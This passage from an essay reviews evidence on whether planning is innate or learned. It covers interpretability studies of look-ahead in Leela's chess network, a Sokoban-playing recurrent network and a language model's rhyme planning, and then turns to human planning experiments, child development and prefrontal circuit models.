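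Many everyday problems are more like reasoning in text than like chess. Someone planning a wedding has no list of legal moves and no reliable way to score a half-finished plan. If tree search works poorly under those conditions, it is less likely to have evolved as a built-in part of the brain, and a looser method of proposing and checking plans might have been more useful.

Written reasoning can also work well on formal planning problems. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared several language models with LAMA, a hand-coded planner that searches. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, solved about as many standard problems as LAMA did. All the language models did worse when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, although such changes had hurt earlier models more. A hand-coded planner treats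 every name as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't rely on what the names mean. The models' difficulty resembles people's trouble with Wason's abstract cards, and it may well be smaller in newer models.

Chess has been harder for models that reason in words. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level this way. The best reasoning model it cited was OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition between AI models in 2025. However, models don't always need to write out their reasoning to play moderately well. In the study by Ruoss and colleagues, the older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against other programs by just continuing the written record of each game.

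### What is left of the argument from cost

Byrnes was right that the same procedure can take far more computation on one kind of machine than on another, as when a language model imitates a search by writing out its reasoning. A model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes, because it multiplies and adds once for each weight. Monroe and colleagues' chess network evaluates a whole position with 7.6 billion, so a program using it could evaluate about 46 positions with the computation the language model needs to write one word. A search of 400 positions would take about as much computation as writing nine words, which is hardly enough to describe one line of play.

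The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the assumption that a network has to imitate the search step by step. The chess networks learned to give roughly the answers that a search would give, and one of them does so in a single pass, with about a four-hundredth of the computation needed to evaluate 400 positions. Their main drawback is lower accuracy, especially when the answer depends on a long sequence of moves. MCTSnets avoid much of the computation in another way, because their layout already suits search. None of these experiments tests the generic recurrent network that Byrnes had in mind, so his figure of a million remains a guess.

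The extra computation that emulation requires is therefore a reason to doubt that a brain learned to run a large, exact tree search on unsuitable circuits. It is a much weaker reason to think that planning must be built in, since people rarely need such a search and a rough approximation can take little computation. A better argument for Byrnes's side is that the strongest searchless chess networks all learned their approximations from programs that searched, and playing without search has so far improved them only a little. A child has no program like Stockfish to evaluate her options, though some much simpler kind of planning that she can already do might serve the same purpose.

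## What trained networks compute when they plan

A chess network without hand-coded search might still look ahead. Its layers could compute what would follow from a move and use the result to choose. Or it might rely only on learned heuristics, such as a tendency to attack two pieces at once with a knight whenever the position allows it. Both methods could produce the same move, so researchers have to examine the activity inside the network to tell which one it uses.

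Researchers mainly use two methods, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a simple decoder that learns to predict something, such as a move the network will make later, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing or deleting some of the activity and checking whether the output changes as expected, as in the tests that swapped activity between sums in GPT-J.

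### The third move in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both tools to Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. This helps researchers because information about a move mostly sits on the squares the move involves.

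Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably did. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any that a much smaller network could solve or in which the opponent's reply wasn't obvious. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the winning line. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent h4 while choosing g6.

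For each puzzle, the researchers made a copy of the board with one detail changed, such as an extra pawn. They picked changes that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. Look-ahead should pick up such details, which a simple intuition should mostly miss. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. If this made the winning move less likely, the original activity had contained information that Leela's output depended on.

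Replacing the activity on the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. If p starts at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.15, and p falls to 13%. Replacing the activity on the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the destinations of the first and third moves and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce p from 50% to 37%.

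One attention head in the network's layer 12 often copies this information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues deleted only that connection, one number among about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

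Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. When the third move was a knight move, cutting the knight heads' connections from its destination made the network worse at finding the first move, and the same was true of rooks and bishops. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from the square it would reach. A probe identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

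This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions chosen because they were likely to need it. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the square the first piece had moved to. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers several lines. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

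Leela's designers supplied some of what a planner needs. The input for each square includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, and a filter removes illegal moves from the output. The network also learned from games in which an earlier version had used Monte Carlo tree search. But nobody designed the head in layer 12 to carry information about a later move, so training must have produced that function.

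### When the network finds the right move and drops it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network and found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They read out a move after every layer by sending that layer's activity straight to the output stage. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured a check, and the network settled on the winning knight sacrifice only at the end.

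In other puzzles, by contrast, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles in which the network could find its remaining moves when given the first one.

Among the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3%, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates who is winning, was more favorable after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

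Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. The third move's destination was again unusually important. Deleting the same connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network was still looking ahead, but a later step overrode the result. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final stage of the last layer could have overridden it.

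Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they took handwritten measures of features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of move would change a measure on average:

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer gives move m, and c is the measure. If a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that loses 20, the result is 7 − 6, or +1. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

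The researchers then used ordinary positions to find a change in internal activity that would make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. When they added this change in layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, and changes in random directions helped much less. However, with the change the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so making the network bolder does more than recover answers it had already found. The experiment shows that caution contributes to the problem, but not that it explains all of it.

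The preference probably works well in ordinary games. Leela is trained to agree with tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training would therefore have corrected these mistakes if such positions had come up, but they most likely never did.

The forum post's prediction that training would produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" was therefore only partly right about Leela, which has both look-ahead and heuristics. A network can contain a planning algorithm and still output something other than that algorithm's answer. The same could be true of people. Someone who makes an impulsive choice may have foreseen the result and followed a habit anyway, so her choice is weak evidence that she can't plan.

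### Learning to plan from reward alone

Leela's network had a tree search to learn from. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with no hand-coded search, solved examples or separate world model. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network saw the board and received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and small penalties for removing one from a target and for each step.

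The engineers did give the network a layout that suits a puzzle in which everything moves one square at a time. Its memory cells form a grid that lines up with the board, and each cell repeatedly updates using its neighbours. Three layers of these cells run three times before every move. But nothing in the layout represents a plan or a search tree.

After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN with a built-in tree, solved 57% with the same amount of practice. A similar recurrent network without the grid solved 74%, so the grid clearly mattered. But a large network with no recurrence solved 96%, so most levels didn't require repeated computation.

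The amount of practice also matters when comparing the network with people. At one step per second without sleep, a billion steps would take about 32 years. The network solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps, which would take about 230 days at that rate. A child has years of experience, but it covers far more than one puzzle.

### How the Sokoban network makes a plan

Solving the levels doesn't prove that the network plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

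The researchers guessed that the network might spread a plan across the board, with the cells for each square recording which way a box will next leave that square and from which side the player will next enter it. Probes that read the network's activity for a single square predicted both far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly joined into routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target.

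Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and the network normally took the short one. They added activity that meant "never go here" along the short path and activity that meant "go this way" on the long one. The player then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random activity. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

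Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels. Their changes to a box's direction worked 49% of the time, or 83% if they counted any new direction that didn't immediately get the box stuck. Changes to the player's path worked only 7% of the time. The plan therefore seems to be mainly about the boxes, and the player's movements seem to follow from it. A probe could predict a box's direction 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

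In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network's weights form these routes. They found that many of the numbers stored for each square have a simple meaning, such as "a box here will go right". If that number is high, some weights raise the corresponding number one square further to the right, which extends the route. Other weights extend routes backwards from a target or make them turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so an alternative can replace it.

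Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are active in the network at first, but the weights make the two directions suppress each other at the box's square, so a slightly stronger signal for one soon eliminates the other. Removing these weights left both routes active.

This mechanism encodes what a push does only in that the weights that extend a route move its next step to the square where the box would land. The negative numbers keep the route out of walls. This amounts to part of a world model, which the network learned from reward.

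Whether the process counts as search is less clear. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it wasn't search, because they couldn't find a separate value for each plan. The later study found competing routes and signals that work somewhat like values. But the network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner, not because those signals measure length.

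The Sokoban network's method is closer to the planner that Byrnes thinks the brain has built in, where pieces of a scene strengthen or suppress each other, and is different from AlphaZero's tree search. The network learned a small version of that planner, helped by a layout in which neighbouring squares can easily exchange signals. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it's still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

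### Why extra time helps

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels if they made it wait before its first move. The network kept computing while the board stayed the same. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the routes it planned became longer and more accurate during these extra steps. Waiting helped most in levels where pushing the first box too soon would make the puzzle unsolvable.

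The network also learned to delay without being forced to. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. When the researchers forced the network to wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. When they trained another version that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, it stood still more often. A few wasted steps lose fewer points than an irreversible mistake, so training by reward can produce some control over how long to plan.

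This control has limits. When the researchers adapted the network to larger boards with long zigzag corridors, it solved boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it waited. A hand-coded search could keep following the corridor. In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times stronger, so the method could handle longer routes than the trained weights allowed.

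The two kinds of network compare as follows:

| Part of the planner | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Partly supplied, as lists of reachable squares | Partly identified, and learned |
| Simulating what follows | Learned | Learned, on a supplied grid that updates repeatedly |
| Control of what to consider | Learned | Learned, including when to delay |
| Evaluation | Learned from tree search and game results | Learned from reward |
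| Choice of action | Learned, with illegal moves filtered out | Learned |

### Planning a rhyme

Language models can also prepare for a word several words before they write it. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote any of the second line. It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

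When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that word doesn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and was writing towards it, much as the Sokoban network extends routes backwards from a target. But the model, like DeepSeek's R1, had learned from people's writing. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts studied, whereas the Sokoban weights work the same way on any board.

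### Where networks fail to learn search

Training can also fail to produce look-ahead on a problem that looks easy. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model sees the connections in a jumbled order and has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step requires a choice, because after that each point leads to just one other. The simple solution is to trace the path back from the goal.

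During training, however, the model is given the correct path so far and has to predict only the next point. It can do this by following the arm it is already on, without using the goal. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. Because the shortcut gets nearly every step right, training provides little signal for learning to trace the path back. The model still has to guess the first step, and with five arms it would be right 20% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because the shortcut works on every example. In one experiment in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), accuracy on the first step of new graphs stayed at chance.

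The fault here lies in how the model was taught. The Sokoban network couldn't use this shortcut, because nobody showed it correct solutions.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn to find connections in a graph if they train on the right mix of examples. But learning to do this gets harder as the graphs grow, and neither larger models nor written intermediate steps solved the problem. The paper leaves open whether much larger models would.

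A lack of layers probably isn't the main obstacle. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. For example, one layer could combine single steps into two-step connections, the next could combine those into four-step connections, and ten layers could cover 1,024 steps. A network may therefore have enough layers for an efficient search that gradient descent doesn't find.

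Newer language models have overcome some of these difficulties in practice. GPT-5's success on standard planning problems suggests that large models can handle fairly long plans when they write out their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a larger transformer could learn to search a large graph in a single pass.

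## What people do when they plan

Researchers can change the activity inside a trained network and see how its plan changes, but with people they usually have only the choices, how long each one took, and sometimes where the person was looking. So they write a candidate planning algorithm as a computer program and check how well it predicts what people do. The programs that fit best search only a small part of the tree of possible actions. But a good fit doesn't show whether people's way of planning is built in or learned.

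### Planning or repeating what worked

Psychologists distinguish two ways of choosing. Model-free choice repeats actions that brought rewards, without representing why they did. Model-based choice uses a world model to work out where each action is likely to lead. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to tell the two apart.

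A person first picks one of two symbols, A or B, which takes her to a green or a blue screen. A leads to green 70% of the time and to blue 30%, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so she has a reason to keep learning.

The informative trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose she picks A, unexpectedly lands on blue, and wins. If she simply repeats what worked, she will pick A again. If she plans, she will notice that blue now looks better and that B is the more reliable way to get there. Say she thinks the best symbol on blue pays 60% of the time and the best one on green pays 40%. Her chances of winning are then:

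A: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46

B: 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.54

So she should switch to B, although A has just won. The two ways of choosing push her next choice in these directions:

| A led to | Result | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (usual) | Win | A | A |
| Green (usual) | No win | B | B |
| Blue (rare) | Win | A | B |
| Blue (rare) | No win | B | A |

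Seventeen people did about 200 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A reward made 14 of them more likely to repeat their first choice. For 10 of them, the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as it would if they were planning. The best-fitting model mixed the two ways of choosing, with a typical weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

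Later work has made these results harder to interpret. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe arguments that each process can produce the pattern attributed to the other. For example, over 200 trials someone could learn to choose B out of habit after any win on blue, without simulating anything. Someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task, perhaps believing that A is lucky wherever it leads, would look model-free. The original task also gave people little reason to plan, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, and a later version rewarded planning more. The 39% is therefore a poor measure of how well people can plan.

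The successor representation is a method halfway between search and habit. A person stores long-range predictions of which situations tend to follow from each action. When a reward changes, she can combine the new reward with the stored predictions and choose well without imagining the steps in between. But if a road closes, the stored predictions are out of date, so she would at first choose badly. A closed road is therefore a better test of step-by-step planning than a changed reward.

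People may plan in advance rather than at the moment they choose. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite studies in which simulation happened when a reward arrived or during rests between trials. Someone who works out after a win that B is now better can pick B next time without planning again. She is using a stored answer that planning produced. Similarly, AlphaZero's searches during training supply the moves its network later suggests immediately.

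### A search model of four-in-a-row

Two-step tasks are too small to show how people plan in a large decision tree. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a relative of tic-tac-toe in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody could memorise the right move for each.

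The researchers' model of a player first makes a quick estimate of how good a position is by counting patterns that could become four in a row, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding up the results. A best-first search then refines the estimate. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which the quick estimate puts at 2.3 and 1.8. The search starts with White's replies to the 2.3 move. If White's best reply leaves Black with only 0.3, the value of that move drops to 0.3, and the search switches to the other move, which now looks better.

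Best-first search, like AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search, concentrates on promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of many simulations and adds a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. Best-first search instead evaluates moves as if the opponent will pick the strongest reply, and keeps extending whichever line currently looks best. The model also drops moves that initially look poor. To produce human-like mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the estimates and excluded some patterns on each move.

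In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time on an empty board and 6% on a half-full one. The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people well required all three of its main parts: the patterns, the tree search and the oversights. When 30 observers watched parts of games and judged whether people or the model had played them, they were right only 55.4% of the time.

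The model also partly predicted where people looked and how long they thought before each move. The squares it searched overlapped with the ones that ten people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. For thinking time the average correlation was 0.35, which accounts for only about an eighth of the variation. The eye movements are better evidence of search than the moves are, since someone who recalled an answer would have less reason to look at squares that matter several moves later.

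Kuperwajs and colleagues look for what such a model leaves out by training a neural network to predict people's moves and finding positions where it does better than the search model. In four-in-a-row, this led them to add a bias in the opening and some adjustments near the end of the game. People may still be searching even when the network predicts their moves better, because it may have learned roughly what a search would return, as the chess transformer did from Stockfish, along with habits that people have on top of their search.

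### How practice changes the search

Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. They measured planning depth by the length of the best line of play in the model's tree, counting both players' moves. Depth grew by about one move between the first session and the fifth. People also overlooked fewer patterns, but they didn't get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. The players gained about 90 Elo points, and the researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to better attention.

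Estimated depth also grew outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, it rose by nearly one move between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100. Unlike the people in the laboratory, these players also got better at judging patterns, perhaps because they started out worse at it. Neither group gained the extra depth by playing more slowly.

The depth estimates, mostly four to six moves, are probably too high. They exceed what the players reported and what earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, while people are better at knowing when to stop. A version of the model that stops early gives lower estimates. Depth still increased with expertise in that version, so the increase is more trustworthy than the number of moves.

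In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated depth increased with the time limit, as it should if it measures how much thinking they do. Yet they didn't play any better. Judging by the model's estimates, they overlooked more patterns when they had longer, and this cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

These results bear on an old dispute about chess, which Gobet and Waters (2023) describe in *Searching for answers* as a choice between pattern recognition and look-ahead search. In 1946 Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found no difference between stronger and weaker ones, but the stronger players reconstructed positions from memory more accurately. William Chase and Herbert Simon later added scrambled boards as a comparison and concluded that players store positions as small familiar patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues,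 however, cite experiments in which time pressure or counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely on search.

Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two explanations may be compatible. In their own memory test, experts were better at reconstructing the patterns the model uses to evaluate positions. Someone who recognises these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

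If this is right, we can learn little from the effect of practice about where the search procedure came from. Practice would teach a child patterns that make each evaluation quicker, so she would look further ahead even though her search procedure hadn't changed. This would happen whether she was born with the procedure or had learned all of it.

### Cutting off branches that begin badly

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which branches of a decision tree people ignore. Their 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. Volunteers started from a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, earning as many points as they could. Some moves brought a large loss, but a gain of 140 points sometimes followed.

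A pair of moves that loses 100 points and then wins 140 gains 40 overall. If a volunteer has a 40% chance of stopping after she imagines a large loss, she will value the pair at −100 + 0.6 × 140 = −16 points on average. She may reject a good plan because she sometimes stops before imagining the win.

The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group. When it was 140, volunteers lost no points by ignoring what came after it, because another sequence was always just as good. In the other groups they did lose points this way, and they lost more when the large loss was 70 than when it was 100. The volunteers pruned about as much in all three groups. They weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but that couldn't explain the pruning, because the model still needed pruning to fit their choices.

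Huys and colleagues call the pruning Pavlovian, meaning that a loss triggers it like a reflex, whatever the consequences. Pigeons will keep pecking at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. The volunteers had another such habit. From one of the boxes, a move that lost 20 often let them reach the large gain, so it was usually sensible. With only one move left it was a mistake, because the alternative won 20, but people still made it about 40% of the time. Leela's network dropped winning sacrifices in a similar way.

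The volunteers kept pruning plans that began with a large loss, even when this lowered their scores. That is one of the better behavioural hints that part of human planning is fixed in advance. But in ordinary life a plan that begins with a large loss is usually a bad one, so the volunteers may have arrived with a well-practised habit and had too little time to lose it in a session of an hour and a half.

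The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that people only repeat answers that worked before. Six starting boxes and two to eight moves give 3,048 possible sequences, far too many to try in one session. On half the trials, volunteers had to enter the whole sequence before they saw any result. Even so, a model that searched all the way to the last move matched 77% of their choices. A version that could stop searching early predicted their choices better, and much better than a model of habit did. Adding pruning and a preference for boxes that had often led to rewards raised the match to 91%.

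### When to stop, and what to leave out

A planner has to decide how much to think about a choice. More thought is useful only if it could change the decision. Someone who knows that one route takes 20 minutes and the other at least 40 gains nothing by estimating the second more precisely. If both take about 30 minutes, it may be worth imagining the traffic on each.

Resource-rational theories describe the best way to plan when thinking takes time and effort. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues applied this idea to how people build a decision tree, and van Opheusden and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people's rules for when to stop planning are close to optimal. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe similar evidence from more than 12 million online chess games. Players spent more time on positions where a deep search by the chess engine Stockfish improved on a shallow one, and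 this difference was larger for stronger players.

People can stop planning at a near-optimal time and still prune options in ways that lose them points, because a rule can work well in the situations a person usually meets and fail in an experiment designed to exploit its weakness. Good control over thinking doesn't have to be built in, since the Sokoban network learned from reward alone to walk in circles when it needed more time to plan.

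People also seem to simplify the problem before they search. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people choose which details to represent by weighing how much each one helps against how much it complicates the plan. Someone crossing a crowded room needs to keep track of the table in her way, but not the bookcase behind her. Leaving out details can make the search much smaller. Cutting five options at each of four steps down to two leaves 16 sequences to consider instead of 625. On problems that small, even an inefficient learned search might be fast enough, which weakens the case that the brain must have special machinery for planning.

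### Stepping forward or choosing between whole paths

*Planning in the brain* (2022), a review by Marcelo Mattar and Máté Lengyel, compares the options AI offers for designing a planner with data on behaviour and brain activity. It concludes that brains represent future states in a focused, depth-limited and serial way, meaning that they consider a few promising possibilities, for a limited number of steps, one after another. The review also argues that existing data can't settle more detailed questions about the algorithm.

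That description fits best-first search better than it fits the Sokoban network, which extends several routes at once. It also seems hard to reconcile with Byrnes's theory, in which many pieces of a scene strengthen and weaken each other until a consistent set remains. However, some psychologists describe planning similarly to Byrnes. They treat it as inference, in which a person imagines getting a good result and works out which actions would make it likely.

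Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a test of this idea. People chose their way through a tree of items they had earlier ranked by preference. Their choices fit a model in which whole paths compete, with noisy evidence accumulating for each until one reaches a threshold. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that people settle on a complete scene. But a person could also gather the evidence by imagining one path after another, so the result doesn't rule out a serial search.

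### Following a hidden ball

MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025) describes a more direct test of what people do when they can't follow every possibility. About 150 volunteers had to say which of four paths a hidden ball had taken through a maze. They heard a sound when the ball reached each of two junctions, and had only the timing of the sounds to judge by. The perfect method is to simulate all four paths at once, which the researchers think no human can do.

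The researchers measured how accurately each volunteer judged short intervals, then used this to predict the errors that person would make with different strategies. Everyone's errors best matched the same strategy. People first decided whether the ball had gone left or right, then followed it only on that side. This is hierarchical reasoning, which splits a problem into stages. If the next sound came at the wrong time, they sometimes went back and considered the other side, which is counterfactual reasoning. People with a good memory for the sounds did this more.

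The researchers also trained a neural network on the task. With no restrictions, it tracked the ball accurately and made the right prediction every time. When they took away its ability to follow all the paths, it began to use the hierarchical and counterfactual strategies. When they weakened its memory, its use of the strategies depended on whether it could recall the sounds well enough, as in people.

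A general learner with human limits can develop a human strategy that nobody built into it. This is good evidence that general learning is enough, at least for this part of planning. But the volunteers were predicting where a ball went, not choosing what to do. Evolution could also have produced the same strategy under the same limits, so the match doesn't show that people had to learn it.

### What new problems can show

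Results from unfamiliar problems are the hardest to explain with stored answers. Nobody had shown the volunteers in the box task which sequences to enter, and the four-in-a-row players looked several moves ahead in their first session. People can evidently combine facts they learned separately into a plan they have never seen. This counts against the strongest version of Schmied's theory, in which planning is a collection of behaviours copied from others.

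The four-in-a-row results don't count against a milder version of the view that planning is learned, in which people pick up a general habit of looking ahead from others and then use it in new games. The participants were mostly adults who had probably grown up with board games, mazes and advice to think before they act, so they could have learned this habit before the study. They also knew roughly which patterns mattered in four-in-a-row from the start, so the game wasn't entirely new to them.

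Thinking time also fails to show whether a person's search is learned or built in. A person who takes longer over a position where planning helps is probably doing more than recalling an answer. But the Sokoban network, which learned its method from scratch, also planned better when it had more time.

### How planning develops in children

Children have had less time to learn, and most are poor at planning several steps ahead. *Movement Matters! Understanding the Developmental Trajectory of Embodied Planning* describes a task in which children move a reward down through the levels of a maze. Four-year-olds consider only whether the passages on the next level are open, while five-year-olds can look two levels ahead. Alford, Longo and Ossmy (2026) likewise conclude from a systematic review that the ability to organise two or more actions before moving develops gradually in childhood.

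Unterrainer, Ruh and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Steps Forward in Development*, tested children aged four and five, and again a year later, on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. Even among the youngest, most could solve problems that they could work through one obvious move at a time. Problems that required looking ahead were harder, and the children got better at them with age. Girls improved a great deal between four and five, but boys caught up only at about six.

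Planning continues to develop into adolescence. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* cites research in which children start to spend more time planning before their first move at about age eight and reach the adult level at 14 or 15. The paper suggests that younger children may instead plan as they go. Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016), in *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, report a similar shift from model-free towards model-based choice.

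Children would start slowly if they had to learn to plan, and their slow start makes a complete planner that works from birth unlikely. But abilities can appear late without being learned, just as adult teeth do. Young children may also fail because of limited memory or self-control, as in the task with hidden stickers. A four-year-old may already be able to imagine what follows from an action, but lose track of the first step while imagining the second.

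## Brain circuits for planning: a hand-built model and trained networks

Brain recordings are more direct evidence of a planning circuit than children's behaviour is, but they rarely show how the recorded neurons connect to each other. Some neuroscientists therefore design an artificial circuit that could plan using the kind of activity they see in the brain. They can then train ordinary networks on the same problems and check whether the networks learn the same design. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) did both in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, which is probably the closest comparison so far between a hand-built planner and a trained one.

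### Plans in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer. Jensen and colleagues mention that mice with no cortex at all can solve some spatial memory tasks. But prefrontal damage impairs performance when the rewarded choice keeps changing, or when a task requires the right action at the right time.

Recordings from monkeys and mice suggest how this area might hold a plan. When an animal has to carry out a sequence of actions, its prefrontal neurons represent all the steps at once, with different neurons for different steps. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which monkeys moved a cursor through a maze. Before the monkeys began to move, some neurons were active if the first move would be to the right, others if the second would be to the left, and others if the third would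 be to the left.

This seems to conflict with *Planning in the brain*, which concludes that people consider future states one after another. But a brain could work out a plan one step at a time and then hold the whole plan in memory, so the recordings don't by themselves show how the monkeys found their plans.

### How the spacetime attractor works

A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons that each stand for a direction. Neurons for similar directions excite each other and inhibit neurons for different directions. The activity therefore settles on one direction even when the fly's senses give noisy information. Neuroscientists use the word "attractor" for a pattern that a network settles into.

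Jensen and colleagues designed a network, called a spacetime attractor, that settles on a path instead of a direction. Each neuron represents being in a particular place at a particular time, such as in the kitchen two moves from now. The network therefore has a full set of neurons covering every place for the present, another set for one move ahead, and so on.

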